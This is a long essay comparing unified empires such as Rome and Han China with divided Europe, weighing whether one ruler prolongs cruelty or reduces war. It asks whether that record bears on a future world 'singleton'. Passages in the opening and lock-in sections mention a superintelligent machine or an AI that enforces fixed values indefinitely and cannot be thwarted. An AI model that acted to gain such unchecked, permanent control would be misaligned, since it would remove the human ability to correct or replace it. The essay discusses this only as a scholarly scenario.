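# Unified empires and divided state systems: what history shows about lasting cruelty, and whether it applies to an AI-enabled singleton

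## The question and the terms it needs

Some people who study empires think that rival states check each other's cruelties and that a single ruler makes them permanent. Others think that a single ruler ends war among the peoples of a region and can abolish a cruel practice everywhere at once.

Most of the evidence comes from Rome, the Chinese dynasties, and the many states of Europe after Rome fell. Since Montesquieu, scholars have mostly used those cases to explain why Europe grew rich. The question here is how much people suffered and for how long. It also concerns the future, because some philosophers expect the whole world to come under one top authority. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually come under one. The record of empires is the closest evidence we have about life under such an authority.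 Whether it is close enough is a problem of *transfer*, which means applying a finding from past states to a case outside the sample.

### One ruler, many rulers, and the range between

*Unification* means that one authority rules most of the people in a region that could have held several independent states. Rome is the clearest European example. According to the historian Walter Scheidel in *Escape from Rome*, the empire ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population, and no later power in Europe has ruled more than about 20 percent. *Fragmentation* means that several independent states share such a region over a long time, as they have in Europe since Rome fell. Scheidel calls lasting fragmentation *polycentrism* and considers it the most important precondition for modern economic growth.

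A *universal empire* is a unified state that has no equal rival within the world it knows. The usual examples are Han China, which lasted some four centuries from about 200 BCE, and Rome. Bang and Kołodziejczyk, in *Universal Empire*, trace the claim to universal rule back to the earlier Assyrian and Achaemenid Persian empires, but Rome and Han China came closer than most to achieving it. Scheidel (2007), in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, estimates that the two ruled perhaps half of humanity two thousand years ago. A Han census of 2 CE recorded 59.6 million people, and Scheidel's rough estimate for the Roman empire in the mid-second century is 65 to 75 million, but guesses at the world's population in that period range from 170 to 330 million. The joint share could therefore have been anywhere from under two fifths to nearly four fifths.

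A *hegemon* is the strongest of several independent states, able to shape what the others do without ruling them. Nineteenth-century Britain was a hegemon in its dealings with many weaker governments. Watson (1992), in *The Evolution of International Society*, also applies the word to groups of powers, such as Athens and Sparta together after the Persian wars or the five great European powers after 1815. He stresses that hegemony involves constant bargaining, in which both sides weigh what compliance is worth to them.

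Watson came to doubt that anyone could draw a sharp line between a system of independent states and an empire, and he describes a scale with four bands. Under *independence*, states keep the final say over their own decisions. Under *hegemony*, a strong power influences their foreign relations. Under *dominion*, it also influences their internal government, and under *empire*, it administers them directly. The two ends of the scale, absolute independence and absolute empire, never occur in practice. One power can occupy several bands at once, governing a core directly and keeping looser ties to the areas around it. The British, for example, administered much of India themselves, left the Indian princes in place under supervision, and bargained with independent governments elsewhere.

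The standard contrast between a united China and a divided Europe looks less stark on this scale. Scheidel, using a count by the political scientist Victoria Hui, takes as China's core the territory that the Qin empire held in 214 BCE. A single state held that core for 936 of the next 2,220 years, or 42 percent of the time, so even the classic example of lasting empire was not fully united for most of that period. After the Han collapsed, division lasted more than three centuries. The corresponding figure for the lands that Rome ruled in 14 CE is about 18 percent, all of it more than sixteen centuries ago. According to a review for the Cato Institute, Charlemagne in the ninth century and Napoleon in the early nineteenth later brought Europe partly and briefly under imperial government. The two regions still differ in how often and how completely one state prevailed.

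Empires also differed in how deeply they governed. Qin sorted its population into groups of five and ten whose members had to watch one another and answer for one another's offences. The Roman Republic, which conquered on the same scale, left much of its administration to the friends, clients, slaves and freedmen of a few aristocratic families, and its finances to private contractors. A villager might have felt the effects of Qin rule every week and those of Roman rule hardly at all. When a historian says an abuse persisted "under one ruler", it matters a good deal whether that ruler had any means of stopping it.

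### A world with one authority at the top

A *singleton*, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not specify a form of government, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also counts a world in which everyone shares the same basic values and acts on them together. A singleton might be good, bad or neutral, and its inhabitants might be as free to pursue their own aims as citizens of a liberal democracy.

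What every singleton has in common is the ability to solve problems of coordination that defeat a crowd of independent powers. Arms races are Bostrom's leading example: they are costly even when no war follows, and no single participant can safely stop. Against this he sets one large risk. States go bad too, but when a singleton goes bad a whole civilization goes with it, and several processes that limit the damage from a bad state would no longer work. He lists five:

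- Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system.
- Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs.
- Part of its population may emigrate.
- Science and technology from abroad may filter in.
- More successful societies may serve as models for reform or revolution.

*Exit* means leaving one ruler's territory for another's, and its most familiar form is emigration. Money and ideas can also exit, as when a writer silenced by one king finds a printer under another. Bostrom's list covers failures in general, including economic ruin. The claim that the same pressures work against cruelty goes further, because a state that runs on forced labour may be so rich and well armed that no competitor overtakes it and no neighbour dares to invade. Bostrom also allows that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself, to make up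 for some of what it had lost.

No past empire met the definition. Rome and Han China both claimed to rule the whole world, though they existed at the same time. Rome also fought the Iranian empires to its east, Parthia and then Sasanian Persia, on and off for some seven centuries, and the Han faced the Xiongnu, a confederation of steppe nomads on their northern frontier. The British Empire, the largest ever by area, held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak, according to Wikipedia figures cited in Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026). Empires were also vulnerable to threats from within. Rebels brought down the Qin dynasty soon after it united China, and provincial magnates and generals who became warlords ended the Han dynasty. Scheidel observes that every empire that did not turn into a nation state eventually broke up.

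Empires therefore held part of Bostrom's second power, since they taxed people and allocated land, but they never securely held the first. A subject of Rome had fewer places to flee to than a subject of a small medieval duchy, but he had some. The history of empires can show what happens when outside checks are weak, but it contains no case in which such checks were absent.

### Cruelty, war, and how long things last

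Here, *cruelty* means severe suffering that a practice or institution imposes, such as slavery or judicial torture (courts' use of pain to extract confessions). Deaths in war are counted separately, because they can rise while cruelty falls, or the reverse. *Level* is how much violence or cruelty there is at a given time, and *persistence* is how long an abuse lasts once it is established. These two can also move in opposite directions.

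Suppose an empire has ended war among its provinces but keeps slaves. It looks like a success on a graph of battle deaths, but its slaves and their children live under the threat of the whip. Elsewhere, a dozen small states fight each other constantly. Two of them give up slavery, and the others eventually follow. The empire has less war but more lasting cruelty, so a historian who reports only war or only cruelty will rank the regions wrongly.

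An example with invented numbers shows the effect of duration. Suppose that an empire inflicts one unit of suffering a year and never reforms, while warring states inflict three units a year for a century, then reform and inflict none. After fifty years the empire has inflicted 50 units and the states 150. After three hundred years both totals are 300, and from then on only the empire's grows. So two people who agree on every fact about these places can still prefer different ones, if one cares about the next few generations and the other about the next ten thousand years. The totals also depend on how many years of slavery are as bad as one death in battle, which is a judgement no historian can supply.

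### Two ways for values to lock in

*Lock-in* occurs when a set of values or institutions becomes so hard to change that it lasts for an extremely long time. The idea is central to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Reason's review of the book, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, gives a world government and a dominant AI that executes fixed rules as possible examples. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains why the word is awkward. If it means a condition that nobody can leave, it excludes a ruler who could change things at any time but never does, which he considers one of the central cases. An emperor who could abolish torture in his courts but keeps it all his life is an example.

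MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A struggle between two powers could then count as a lock-in event if its outcome settled much of what came later, even if the winner's regime kept changing. MacAskill concedes that no clear line separates this from the ordinary way the present depends on the past. The plainer sense of the word is easier to use for old empires, because historians can establish how long an institution lasted but can hardly measure how uncertain its future was in the year 100.

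Values can become locked in even if nobody takes over the world. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, a power that never dies and never changes its values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition among many evolving parties in a stable environment makes the "fittest" values the most common. Similarly, a cruel practice may survive because an emperor protects it, or because any state that drops it loses ground to those that keep it.

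Hanson worries more about the central power. He guesses that values would converge much faster if central bodies could regulate competition, and he thinks MacAskill underrates this danger in his own remedies, which include international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. But Hanson doubts that a long-lived ruler is enough to freeze values, because firms, cities and nations can outlast every person in them and their values still change a great deal. MacAskill argues that the future might be different largely because AI systems could enforce a fixed constitution indefinitely.

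MacAskill also describes a route in which defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, and stays so. Many states could then survive side by side with none able to conquer another, without a takeover or a contest that somebody wins. Invasion, one of the checks Bostrom lists, would no longer work as a check even though the world remained divided. Outside pressure on a cruel ruler requires other rulers, but their existence doesn't guarantee it.

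### The two arguments

The case for many states, which can go by the name of the *argument from rivalry*, runs as follows.

1. Any ruler may impose cruel practices or keep those already in place.
2. Where several independent states share a region, abuse costs a ruler something. People and money leave, rivals overtake or attack, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better.
3. A ruler over the whole region escapes most of these costs, and a ruler over the whole world would escape them all. Only resistance from inside could then force a change.
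4. Abuses therefore last longer under one ruler than under many, and they reach more people.

The case for one ruler is the *argument from order*. Watson gives its main point when he writes that order promotes peace and prosperity and that states lose security by being independent.

1. Independent states with no authority above them fight wars, and they arm against one another even in peacetime.
2. War kills people directly, and preparing for it drives rulers to tax, conscript and coerce their own subjects.
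3. A single authority strong enough to disarm the others can stop the fighting and take away the reason for the preparations.
4. The same authority can forbid a cruel practice throughout its territory, whereas a state that gave it up alone might lose ground to rivals that did not.

A person could accept both that unification reduces killing and that it prolongs slavery, because the first claim is about the level of violence and the second is about how long cruelty lasts. The arguments contradict each other over abolition. Advocates of rivalry expect a ruler without competitors to keep a profitable cruelty, since nobody can make him stop. Advocates of order reply that only such a ruler can give up the profit without losing ground to a rival.

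## Why Europe stayed divided and China reunited: Scheidel's thesis

Both arguments rely on comparing China with Europe, which is fair only if nothing else set the two regions apart. If some feature of the land kept Europe divided and also protected it from the worst invasions, a historian who credited division with sparing European lives would have picked the wrong cause. So it matters why Europe stayed divided and China reunited.

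Scheidel addresses this question in *Escape from Rome* (2019), which he wrote to explain why modern economic growth began in north-western Europe. His argument has four steps.

1. Rome and Han China were much alike, and both broke up.
2. New dynasties put China back together, and nobody did the same for Europe.
3. This was no accident. Geography, and the institutions that grew up after Rome, made a second Roman empire very unlikely.
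4. Because no empire returned, European states had to compete with each other, and their rulers had to bargain with nobles, cities and churchmen at home. Modern growth came out of that competition and could not have come out of an empire.

### Two empires that fell the same way

Rome and Qin, the kingdom that first unified China, both grew up on the western edge of a more developed region. Mountains or sea shielded them from the great powers while they built armies of conscripted peasants. Their governments differed greatly at first, but in his 2007 paper Scheidel finds that they became more alike. By the fourth century CE the Roman empire, like the Han before it, had about a hundred provinces with separate civilian and military heads, and about a dozen inspectors oversaw them. In both empires, emperors lived secluded at court while eunuchs gained influence.

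They also broke up in similar ways. Warlords weakened the old political heartland, the west in Rome's case and the north in China's. Conquerors from beyond the frontier then set up kingdoms there, while a traditional government survived in the other half.

The paths of Europe and China split in the sixth century. Justinian, the emperor in Constantinople, sent armies to recover Italy and North Africa, but the recovery soon failed. In China the Sui dynasty reunited north and south, and the Tang dynasty consolidated the reunified empire. Scheidel calls this split, roughly between 500 and 1000, the *First Great Divergence*. Economic historians use "Great Divergence" for the gap in wealth that opened between north-western Europe and China in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

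A geographer in the year 1 might have expected unity to last longer around the Mediterranean than in China. The Mediterranean let Rome move grain and soldiers cheaply in every direction. China's main rivers flow east, so north and south were poorly connected until emperors began digging long canals in the sixth century. But China is compact and has mountains or sea on three sides, while the farmed lands of the west stretch twice as far and have a more open frontier to the north-east.

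### How much of a region one state ruled

Scheidel estimates what share of each region's population lived under its most populous state at a given date, whereas historians of empire usually compare territory. Territory can mislead badly, since on the eve of the First World War Russia held more than a third of Asia's land but fewer than 3 percent of its people. The book's first chapter, whose opening is on Perlego, also explains his test of unity. An empire counts as united until an openly independent state appears inside it, even if local lords had long ignored the emperor. This test favors empires, but it does so equally in every region.

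This is the measure behind the 20 percent ceiling for European powers since Rome. The ceiling is a little too low, because Scheidel estimates in the same chapter that the Russian empire held a quarter of all Europeans in 1815, though that is still far below Rome's share. He warns that his figures could be off by several points and asks readers to trust only the overall pattern. He also measures population shares across the whole area that Rome once ruled, including North Africa and the Near East. The Achaemenid Persians held no more than 30 percent of the people there in the fifth century BCE, and the Ottomans held no larger a share some two thousand years later.

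In China the leading state kept regaining its position. China's core spent 42 percent of years under one state, which fits this pattern, though the figure measures time rather than population share. In *The Great Escape* (2020), Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, writes that periods of unity in Europe grew shorter after the two empires failed, while in China the periods of division grew shorter.

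### Farmland, horsemen and the Church

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* made famous the idea that mountains and jagged coastlines cut Europe into natural countries. This "fractured land" explanation is stronger when it considers where the barriers lie relative to good soil. The plain of northern China is a single block of productive farmland larger than any in Europe. Whoever held it could feed more soldiers than any neighbour, and together with the Yangtze delta it was big enough to dominate the rest of the country. Mountains alone don't explain the difference, because China is more mountainous than Europe, as the economist Mark Koyama explains in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), a long review of Scheidel's book. About 33 percent of China lies above 1,000 metres, against 6 percent of Europe.

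Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng tested this in a 2020 working paper with a computer simulation. They divided Eurasia into hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbouring states come into conflict, terrain and land productivity determine who wins, and larger states form over time. The model includes no emperors or religions, yet a single state always forms in China, Europe tends to stay divided, and other regions fall somewhere in between.

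Turchin objects that the simulated Chinese empires start in the wrong place. Only 1 of the 49 starting points is near Xian, in the north-west, where real unifications most often began, and most of the others are on the east coast. He also doubts the general idea that geography kept Europe divided, arguing that the plain from Bordeaux to Russia has never stopped an army and that seas such as the Mediterranean and the Baltic connected their shores more than they separated them. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about how China unified, but better evidence for the narrower claim that a large farming core makes unity easier to achieve, regardless of who achieves it.

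Turchin's own explanation is the steppe, a belt of grassland that runs some 7,000 kilometres from Manchuria to what is now Romania. After its herders learned to ride, around 1000 BCE, every adult man among them was a mounted archer, with enough horses for all. Herders wanted grain and other farm goods, which they could get by raiding or extortion. The threat from large confederations of riders led farming peoples to form larger states, and the wealth of those states led riders to form larger confederations. Turchin calls the results "mirror empires". The theory fits the map well, since very large empires were common along the steppe frontier and became rarer with distance from it, and all but one of China's unifications began in the north or north-west.

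Ko, Koyama and Sng put a related idea into a formal model in 2018. In their model, China faces one severe threat from one direction, so the best defence is to pool the whole region's taxes and men behind a single frontier. Europe faces weaker threats from several sides. One army cannot guard every frontier, so a single large state has little advantage over several smaller ones that each guard their own. China was also more exposed to the steppe, since no major historical city there was much farther from it than the easternmost major city of western Europe. Scheidel, in *Excerpts from Escape from Rome*, traces this difference to the collision of continents that raised the Alps and the Carpathians, and writes that without the Carpathians the grassland would reach Vienna.

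Cases beyond Europe and China also give the steppe argument some support. Southeast Asia and southern India were also sheltered from steppe riders, and huge empires did not keep returning in either region. But Turchin's agreement with Scheidel is hardly independent, since, as Turchin notes, Scheidel's pages on the steppe rest largely on work by Turchin and his colleagues. Koyama also helped write both models. A further caution is that Rome arose far from the steppe.

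Scheidel argues that Rome was the exception. It began on the margin of the developed world, where no great power interfered, and it mobilised men on a scale its rivals could not match. Koyama estimates that about 5.3 percent of the Roman Republic's whole population was under arms in 225 BCE, compared with 0.5 percent in Qing China around 1700 and 2 percent in England and France at war in the 1690s. Sweden and Prussia matched the Republic in the eighteenth century, but Sweden could not keep it up. Rome also won control of the entire Mediterranean coast, which no later power has held for long.

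The remaining explanation is about who held power after Rome fell. The Chinese state taxed land, and each new dynasty could revive the system. In western Europe the Roman tax system slowly disappeared. Germanic warriors took their pay in land, which gave them their own income and made them hard to command. The king had the title, the landed nobles had the wealth and most of the soldiers, and the Catholic Church had religious authority, which it used to play rulers off against each other. After defeating the other kingdoms, anyone who wanted to rebuild the empire would still have had to create a tax system, break the nobles' power, subdue the cities and control the Church. In China, by contrast, the Han had joined political and moral authority in an official creed that supported the state.

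How much the Church helped keep Europe divided is unclear, because Christianity coexisted easily with emperors in Byzantium and Russia. Scheidel, whom Koyama quotes, argues that the key variable was how well a political centre could control its elites, coerce its rivals and collect taxes. Churchmen were more likely to interfere where the centre did these things badly. On that reading, the Church's independence was largely a result of Europe's division, and it then helped to prolong that division.

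### Looking for a second Rome

The claim that Europe was bound to stay divided depends on what would have happened had history gone differently, so Scheidel uses explicit counterfactuals, with two rules. He may change only as much of real history as is needed to make a different outcome possible, and the change must not be arbitrary. His conclusion also must not depend on a chain of further events that the change might have set off. If no small change would have given Europe another dominant empire, he treats its division as robust.

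He applies the method first to Rome's rise. Rome would have been easiest to stop in the late fourth century BCE, if Alexander the Great had marched west. After that, the chances of stopping it shrink quickly. Even Hannibal, who invaded Italy and won great battles there, lacked the men to besiege Rome, and he failed three times to take the much smaller city of Nola.

Scheidel then considers seven moments between the sixth century and the early nineteenth when a second Rome might have emerged. Justinian's attempt was perhaps the best chance, and Koyama agrees that even it was extremely unlikely to succeed. Plague and new invasions struck the eastern empire while it was trying to hold the land it had retaken. Even without the plague, it would still have lacked the reserves of soldiers that the Republic had used to take and hold the west.

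The Mongols beat European armies in the field in the 1240s, but they would have struggled to hold western Europe. Each rider needed about ten horses, and there was not enough grass for them. According to the Cato Institute review, Scheidel also points to the many stone castles, each of which needed its own siege, and the lack of a central government that could surrender on behalf of the rest. A great Mongol victory would probably have left the lands beyond it more divided.

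By the sixteenth century, when Habsburg possessions included Spain and the Netherlands, other states had learned to ally against any power that grew too strong. They later allied against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Scheidel's chart of population shares shows Napoleon's empire as a modest, short-lived bump.

The Habsburg case is the most open to dispute. A reviewer in Reason argues that Spain could easily have defeated the Dutch, and that a dominant Spain would have stifled Europe much as an empire would, especially if it had restored the Catholic monopoly. If so, "a second Rome" is too high a bar, because a power well short of Rome could have ended the competition on which the rest of the thesis depends. But the reviewer also gives a structural reason to doubt a Habsburg victory. Several states adopted gunpowder warfare at about the same time, so none gained a decisive head start.

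Seven small chances can also add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empire had an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding at each of the seven moments. The chance of at least one success is then about 52 percent. At 2 percent each, it is about 13 percent. To call Europe's division robust, Scheidel needs the chance at each moment to be closer to 2 percent, but his method gives a verdict of "implausible" rather than a probability.

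Turchin would allow only counterfactuals based on explicit mathematical models. That would force historians to state their assumptions, but the assumptions could still be false. Koyama gives an example. In 1964 Robert Fogel used a standard economic model to conclude that railways had done little for American growth. Later economists relaxed the assumption that every input already earned exactly what it added to output, and found that railways mattered much more. Koyama accepts Scheidel's approach because it needs to show only that the odds of a lasting empire were low and falling, and he thinks it does.

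### From division to growth

Scheidel's fourth and most ambitious step is to argue that all the things scholars have credited for Europe's rise, including parliaments, colonies, science, merchant values and constant war, needed Europe to be free of a dominant empire. If Rome had survived, he expects it would have behaved like Byzantium, which managed its church, regulated its economy and never adopted self-governing towns, guilds, public debt or parliaments.

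Two of Scheidel's examples show how the mechanism works. In the early fifteenth century the Ming court sent large fleets on long, expensive voyages, then stopped them when opinion at court changed, and there was no rival court to continue them. In Europe, competition kept expeditions going, and they led to conquest overseas. Division also protected dissenting ideas. Princes and bishops wanted to suppress heresy as much as any emperor did, but they could not coordinate across borders, so an author wanted in one state could move to another. Scheidel stresses that this freedom came at first from failed enforcement and owed little to tolerance.

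Some of the evidence comes from China. Turchin points to the Warring States period before the Qin conquest, when Confucianism, Taoism and other schools of thought took shape. He also cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that Chinese gunpowder weapons developed rapidly in times of division and stalled under unified dynasties. These comparisons are useful because they hold China's geography and much of its culture constant while the number of states changes.

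Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) warns against too sharp a contrast. China was often divided and often at war before 1683, when the Qing dynasty imposed a long peace, so a competitive state system cannot account for most of the earlier differences in weapons between east and west. Andrade accepts that competition between states drove military innovation, but disputes when Europe and China began to differ in the level of such competition. Ko, Koyama and Sng find that war was more common in Europe, but that the most devastating premodern wars were in China.

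The *Reason* review asks why, if division breeds innovation, more than a thousand years passed between the fall of Rome and the industrial revolution. Koyama replies that institutions changed early, but much of western Europe remained poorer than the richest parts of Asia for centuries. Earlier clusters of small states did grow rich. Income per head in fifteenth-century Italy was higher than Britain's would be until after 1800. But city-states were too small to pay for their own defence against large neighbours. Medieval Europe produced, perhaps for the first time, a lasting system of medium-sized states. The reply is reasonable but hard to test, because a cause that may take a millennium to act is compatible with almost any sequence of events.

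Koyama's main complaint is that historians can link fragmentation to parliaments, science, exploration and war, but can't yet tell where it was decisive and where it was one influence among many. He also finds the treatment of India and the Middle East thin. Scheidel ranks both as less suited to empire than East Asia and more suited than Europe, but only Europe gets the full counterfactual treatment. Turchin is more impressed by the book's range across Eurasia. They may both be right, since a brief look at many regions can support a theory of why empires form and still reveal little about what empires did to the people inside them. On that second question, the book's detailed comparison covers only Europe and China.

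### Clans and corporations

*Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), by the economists Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini, offers a rival account in which the number of states is only part of the explanation. It starts with the groups people relied on beyond the household. In China these were mostly clans, whose members shared a male ancestor. A clan might own land, support its poor, pay for schooling and settle quarrels between members. In Europe they were more often corporations in the old sense, such as guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns, which unrelated people joined by choice and ran by agreed rules. Members of a corporation had to learn to deal fairly with strangers, whereas clan members owed most to their kin.

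Governments adapted to the groups they found. Chinese officials could leave much of the job of keeping local order to the clans. European rulers had to negotiate taxes with towns and other bodies with their own charters and interests, and those negotiations produced parliaments and much of the law that later protected business.

The two accounts overlap. Scheidel draws on Mokyr's earlier work about Europe's market for ideas, and Koyama cites research that credits the medieval Church with breaking up large kin groups and so preparing the way for representative government. The accounts differ on whether Europe's corporations depended on its political division. If Scheidel is right that only a divided Europe could have had an independent Church and self-governing towns, corporations were one of the ways division helped Europe grow rich. If corporations grew mainly out of European family life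 and religion, a united Europe might still have had them, and a permanently divided China organized around clans might have stayed poor. Koyama names a persistently divided China as one of the cases that nobody has yet worked through.

This dispute among economists also matters for the study of cruelty. Suppose Europeans gave up an abusive practice before the Chinese did. If clans and corporations explain most of the differences between the two societies, Europe's earlier change would be weak evidence about the effects of having many states rather than one.

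### What the thesis leaves open about cruelty

*Escape from Rome* is about wealth, knowledge and power. Using it in the argument from rivalry requires at least two more premises. The first is that cruelty put rulers at a disadvantage against their rivals, as bad guns and bad finances did. Kings copied their neighbours' cannon because cannon won wars, but it is much less obvious that a king gained anything over his rivals by giving up judicial torture. The second is that competition helped the people who suffered most. Turchin comes closest to supplying a mechanism. He argues that under intense competition, rulers and elites have to compromise with commoners because they need their taxes and their sons as soldiers, and that states that fail to cooperate disappear, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century. That gives a king a reason to treat taxpayers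 and recruits better, but much less reason to treat slaves better, since he can take their labour without bargaining.

The book also gives some support to the argument from order. Scheidel accepts that Rome gave Europe a peace it has never matched in scale or length. He thinks this peace came with stagnation, the end of Greek democracy, and the state's attempt first to suppress Christianity and then to take it over. He is just as plain about the harms of division. "Humanity paid a staggering price for modernity," he writes in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute review, and in a footnote he calls "interstate competition" a euphemism for pointless warfare and protectionism that hurt consumers. The Stanford News (2019) interview describes the fifteen centuries from Rome's fall to the Second World War as full of conflict and suffering. An essay in The Spectator on the same thesis adds colonialism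 and slavery, which "scarred entire continents", and raises the question of whether habits of disunity now hinder cooperation that the whole world needs.

Scheidel argues that the European societies that became better at producing wealth and knowledge also became better at dominating other peoples, and he calls these abilities inextricably intertwined.

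## Whether unification reduced killing

What can be called the *pacification argument* holds that when one authority disarms its rivals, war inside its borders becomes rarer, so fewer people die by violence. The best-known example is the peace that Scheidel credits to Rome. The argument can fail at any of these steps. A ruler may claim a province without disarming the magnates who run it. Wars may become rarer but much larger. A government that has stopped its provinces from fighting each other may kill people itself or send its army across the frontier.

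### Hobbes, Kant and the peace of a single ruler

The reasoning comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as England's civil wars were ending. People are equal enough, he argues, that even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with helpers. Where nobody keeps order, they fight for gain, safety and reputation. Fear drives even peaceable people to attack first, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and will grow strong enough to crush anyone who only defends himself. His remedy is for everyone to hand their strength to one man or assembly, whose power to terrify lets them all stop fighting.

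Hobbes doesn't call for an emperor over all kings, though his reasoning about men seems to apply to kings too. He writes that kings do live like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But they keep their subjects in work by doing so, and their rivalry doesn't bring the misery of life without any government. He also argues that a commonwealth doesn't have to include everybody, only enough people to deter the enemy it fears from attacking.

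Modern versions of the argument often overlook this distinction. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), the historian Ian Morris argues that conquest built large states, which made life safer. He estimates that roughly 10 to 20 percent of people died violently in Stone Age societies, compared with 2 to 5 percent in the great ancient empires. The Stone Age figures rest on a small number of excavated graves and on modern peoples who live without states, and archaeologists disagree about how typical these are. Even if the figures are right, they mostly compare life without a state to life in one, and a small state with working courts may already provide most of the benefit. Morris also thinks violence rose again after the ancient empires broke up. That claim bears more directly on whether unification reduced killing, but the evidence for those centuries is even thinner.

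In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant accepts that independent neighbours are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, unless a federation restrains them. He still prefers them to a "universal monarchy", because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. The result would be a "soulless despotism" that stifles the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy. He doesn't explain why weak laws would produce a despot, but presumably a ruler who can't govern distant provinces by law governs them by fear. Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses the danger of despotism in a state of states created by coercion. If coercion is the main problem, a federation that states joined freely might avoid it, but Rome and Qin both unified by conquest.

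Kant's reply is compatible with a long peace under unification. He objects to counting that peace without also counting the despotism that comes with it and the anarchy that follows, so a fair test has to include all three.

### Frequent wars and very large ones

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, used separate sources for how often people fought and how many died. They measured frequency with Peter Brecke's catalogue, which lists 3,708 conflicts between 1400 and 1800 and includes any with at least 32 violent deaths a year. They kept only military conflicts and removed persecutions, such as those of Jews, so their count excludes governments' killing of their own unarmed subjects. They took death tolls from a compendium by Matthew White, an American librarian who collects the tolls of wars and atrocities.

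The higher frequency of war measured in Europe comes from wars between settled states, since wars against nomads were more prominent in China. The evidence that China's wars were deadlier comes from a few cases. Before 1750 the sources record five wars with more than five million deaths in China and two in Europe. Of the European wars, only the Thirty Years War of 1618–48 matched the worst Chinese ones. A fixed threshold of five million exaggerates the contrast, because China often had a larger population. The Thirty Years War may have killed a fifth of the population in the German lands, where most of the fighting took place, so a divided Europe also suffered a catastrophe on the Chinese scale.

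Population figures avoid the threshold problem. Ko and colleagues found that China's population swung up and down more than Europe's. They cite the historian Dieter Kuhn's estimate that it fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, while the Mongols were conquering China. It may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongols' own dynasty, the Yuan, collapsed. Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after Rome was caused by a plague, the fourteenth-century Black Death. The timing also suggests a link with unification. The two regions' populations were about equally variable before about 400, when empires ruled both, and between 400 and 600, when both were divided. A clear difference appeared only after China settled into unity and Europe into division. But the estimates are 50 to 200 years apart, so they can miss the effects of individual wars.

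Ko and colleagues trace these swings to the single frontier defence that favoured unity in their model. It keeps taxes low, but a breach exposes everyone behind it, whereas in Europe the failure of one state didn't bring down the rest. That is a real weakness of unity, but China was also more exposed to nomads. It was in the path of six of the seven major nomadic waves since the first century CE, while Europe was in the path of only two. All the great Chinese disasters they name involved nomads or their descendants. Across 203 decades of Chinese history, they also find that each additional nomadic attack per decade is associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher long-run chance of unity. If nomadic attacks caused both the unity and the disasters, a divided China would have faced the same attacks with smaller armies, and might have suffered as much or more.

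Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, doubt that war was rarer in China than in Europe. They mapped major land conflicts between 1000 and 1799, using reference works by two military historians for Europe and a catalogue by the Nanjing Military Academy for China. They found 856 in Europe and 1,468 in China. Over those centuries, Europe averaged nearly 85 sovereign states and China 1.5.

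The two regions differed more in the kind of war they had. In Europe, the great majority of the conflicts were battles or sieges between rival states. In China, more than 65 percent were rebellions and civil wars. Regional elites led more than 20 percent of all China's conflicts, and mass revolts made up another 30 percent. More than 80 percent of China's external conflicts were against nomads, which leaves at most about a hundred against settled foreign powers in eight centuries. Unification nearly abolished the kind of war that the argument from order is about, but a great deal of internal war took its place. Dincecco and Wang's explanation is much like Kant's argument. The court struggled to supervise officials in distant provinces, and centralization may itself have enlarged revolts by giving scattered grievances the same target.

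Neither side of this disagreement has quite the right measure. Dincecco and Wang don't weight conflicts by deaths, so a skirmish adds as much to the total as the fall of a dynasty. An entry for a single siege in a European reference work may also not be comparable to an entry for a whole rebellion in a Chinese one. Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, a short account of the same research, cites Philip Hoffman's finding that early modern China fought interstate wars in 56 percent of years, England in 53 percent and France in 52. But these years of war aren't equivalent, because a campaign on China's north-western frontier left a farmer near Guangzhou undisturbed, whereas France was small enough for a war to affect most of its people through recruitment or taxes.

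Even the line between civil and foreign war depends partly on who kept the records. The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn’t China Give Birth to Democracy?* praises the data set but argues that categories from Western history sometimes fit China poorly. When a Chinese governor stopped obeying the emperor and fought him, chroniclers recorded a rebellion, whereas a German duke who did the same might be listed as a sovereign at war, though the label would have made no difference to the villagers caught in the fighting.

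Whether unification reduced killing also depends on what the unified state did outside its borders. ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars*, an interview with the political scientist David Kang, starts from the observation that medieval Europe had near-constant war while East Asia's great powers were mostly at peace under Chinese hegemony. The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) warns against a rosy version of this, arguing that most observers have paid too much attention to the writings of Confucian officials and too little to the dynasties' records of their own campaigns. In the 1750s, for example, Qing armies destroyed the Zunghars, a people of the western steppe. Wei Yuan, a Chinese historian of the next century, estimated that soldiers killed about 30 percent of them and smallpox about 40 percent. Counts of wars among the settled kingdoms or within China proper leave the Zunghars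 out.

### Soldiers and taxes

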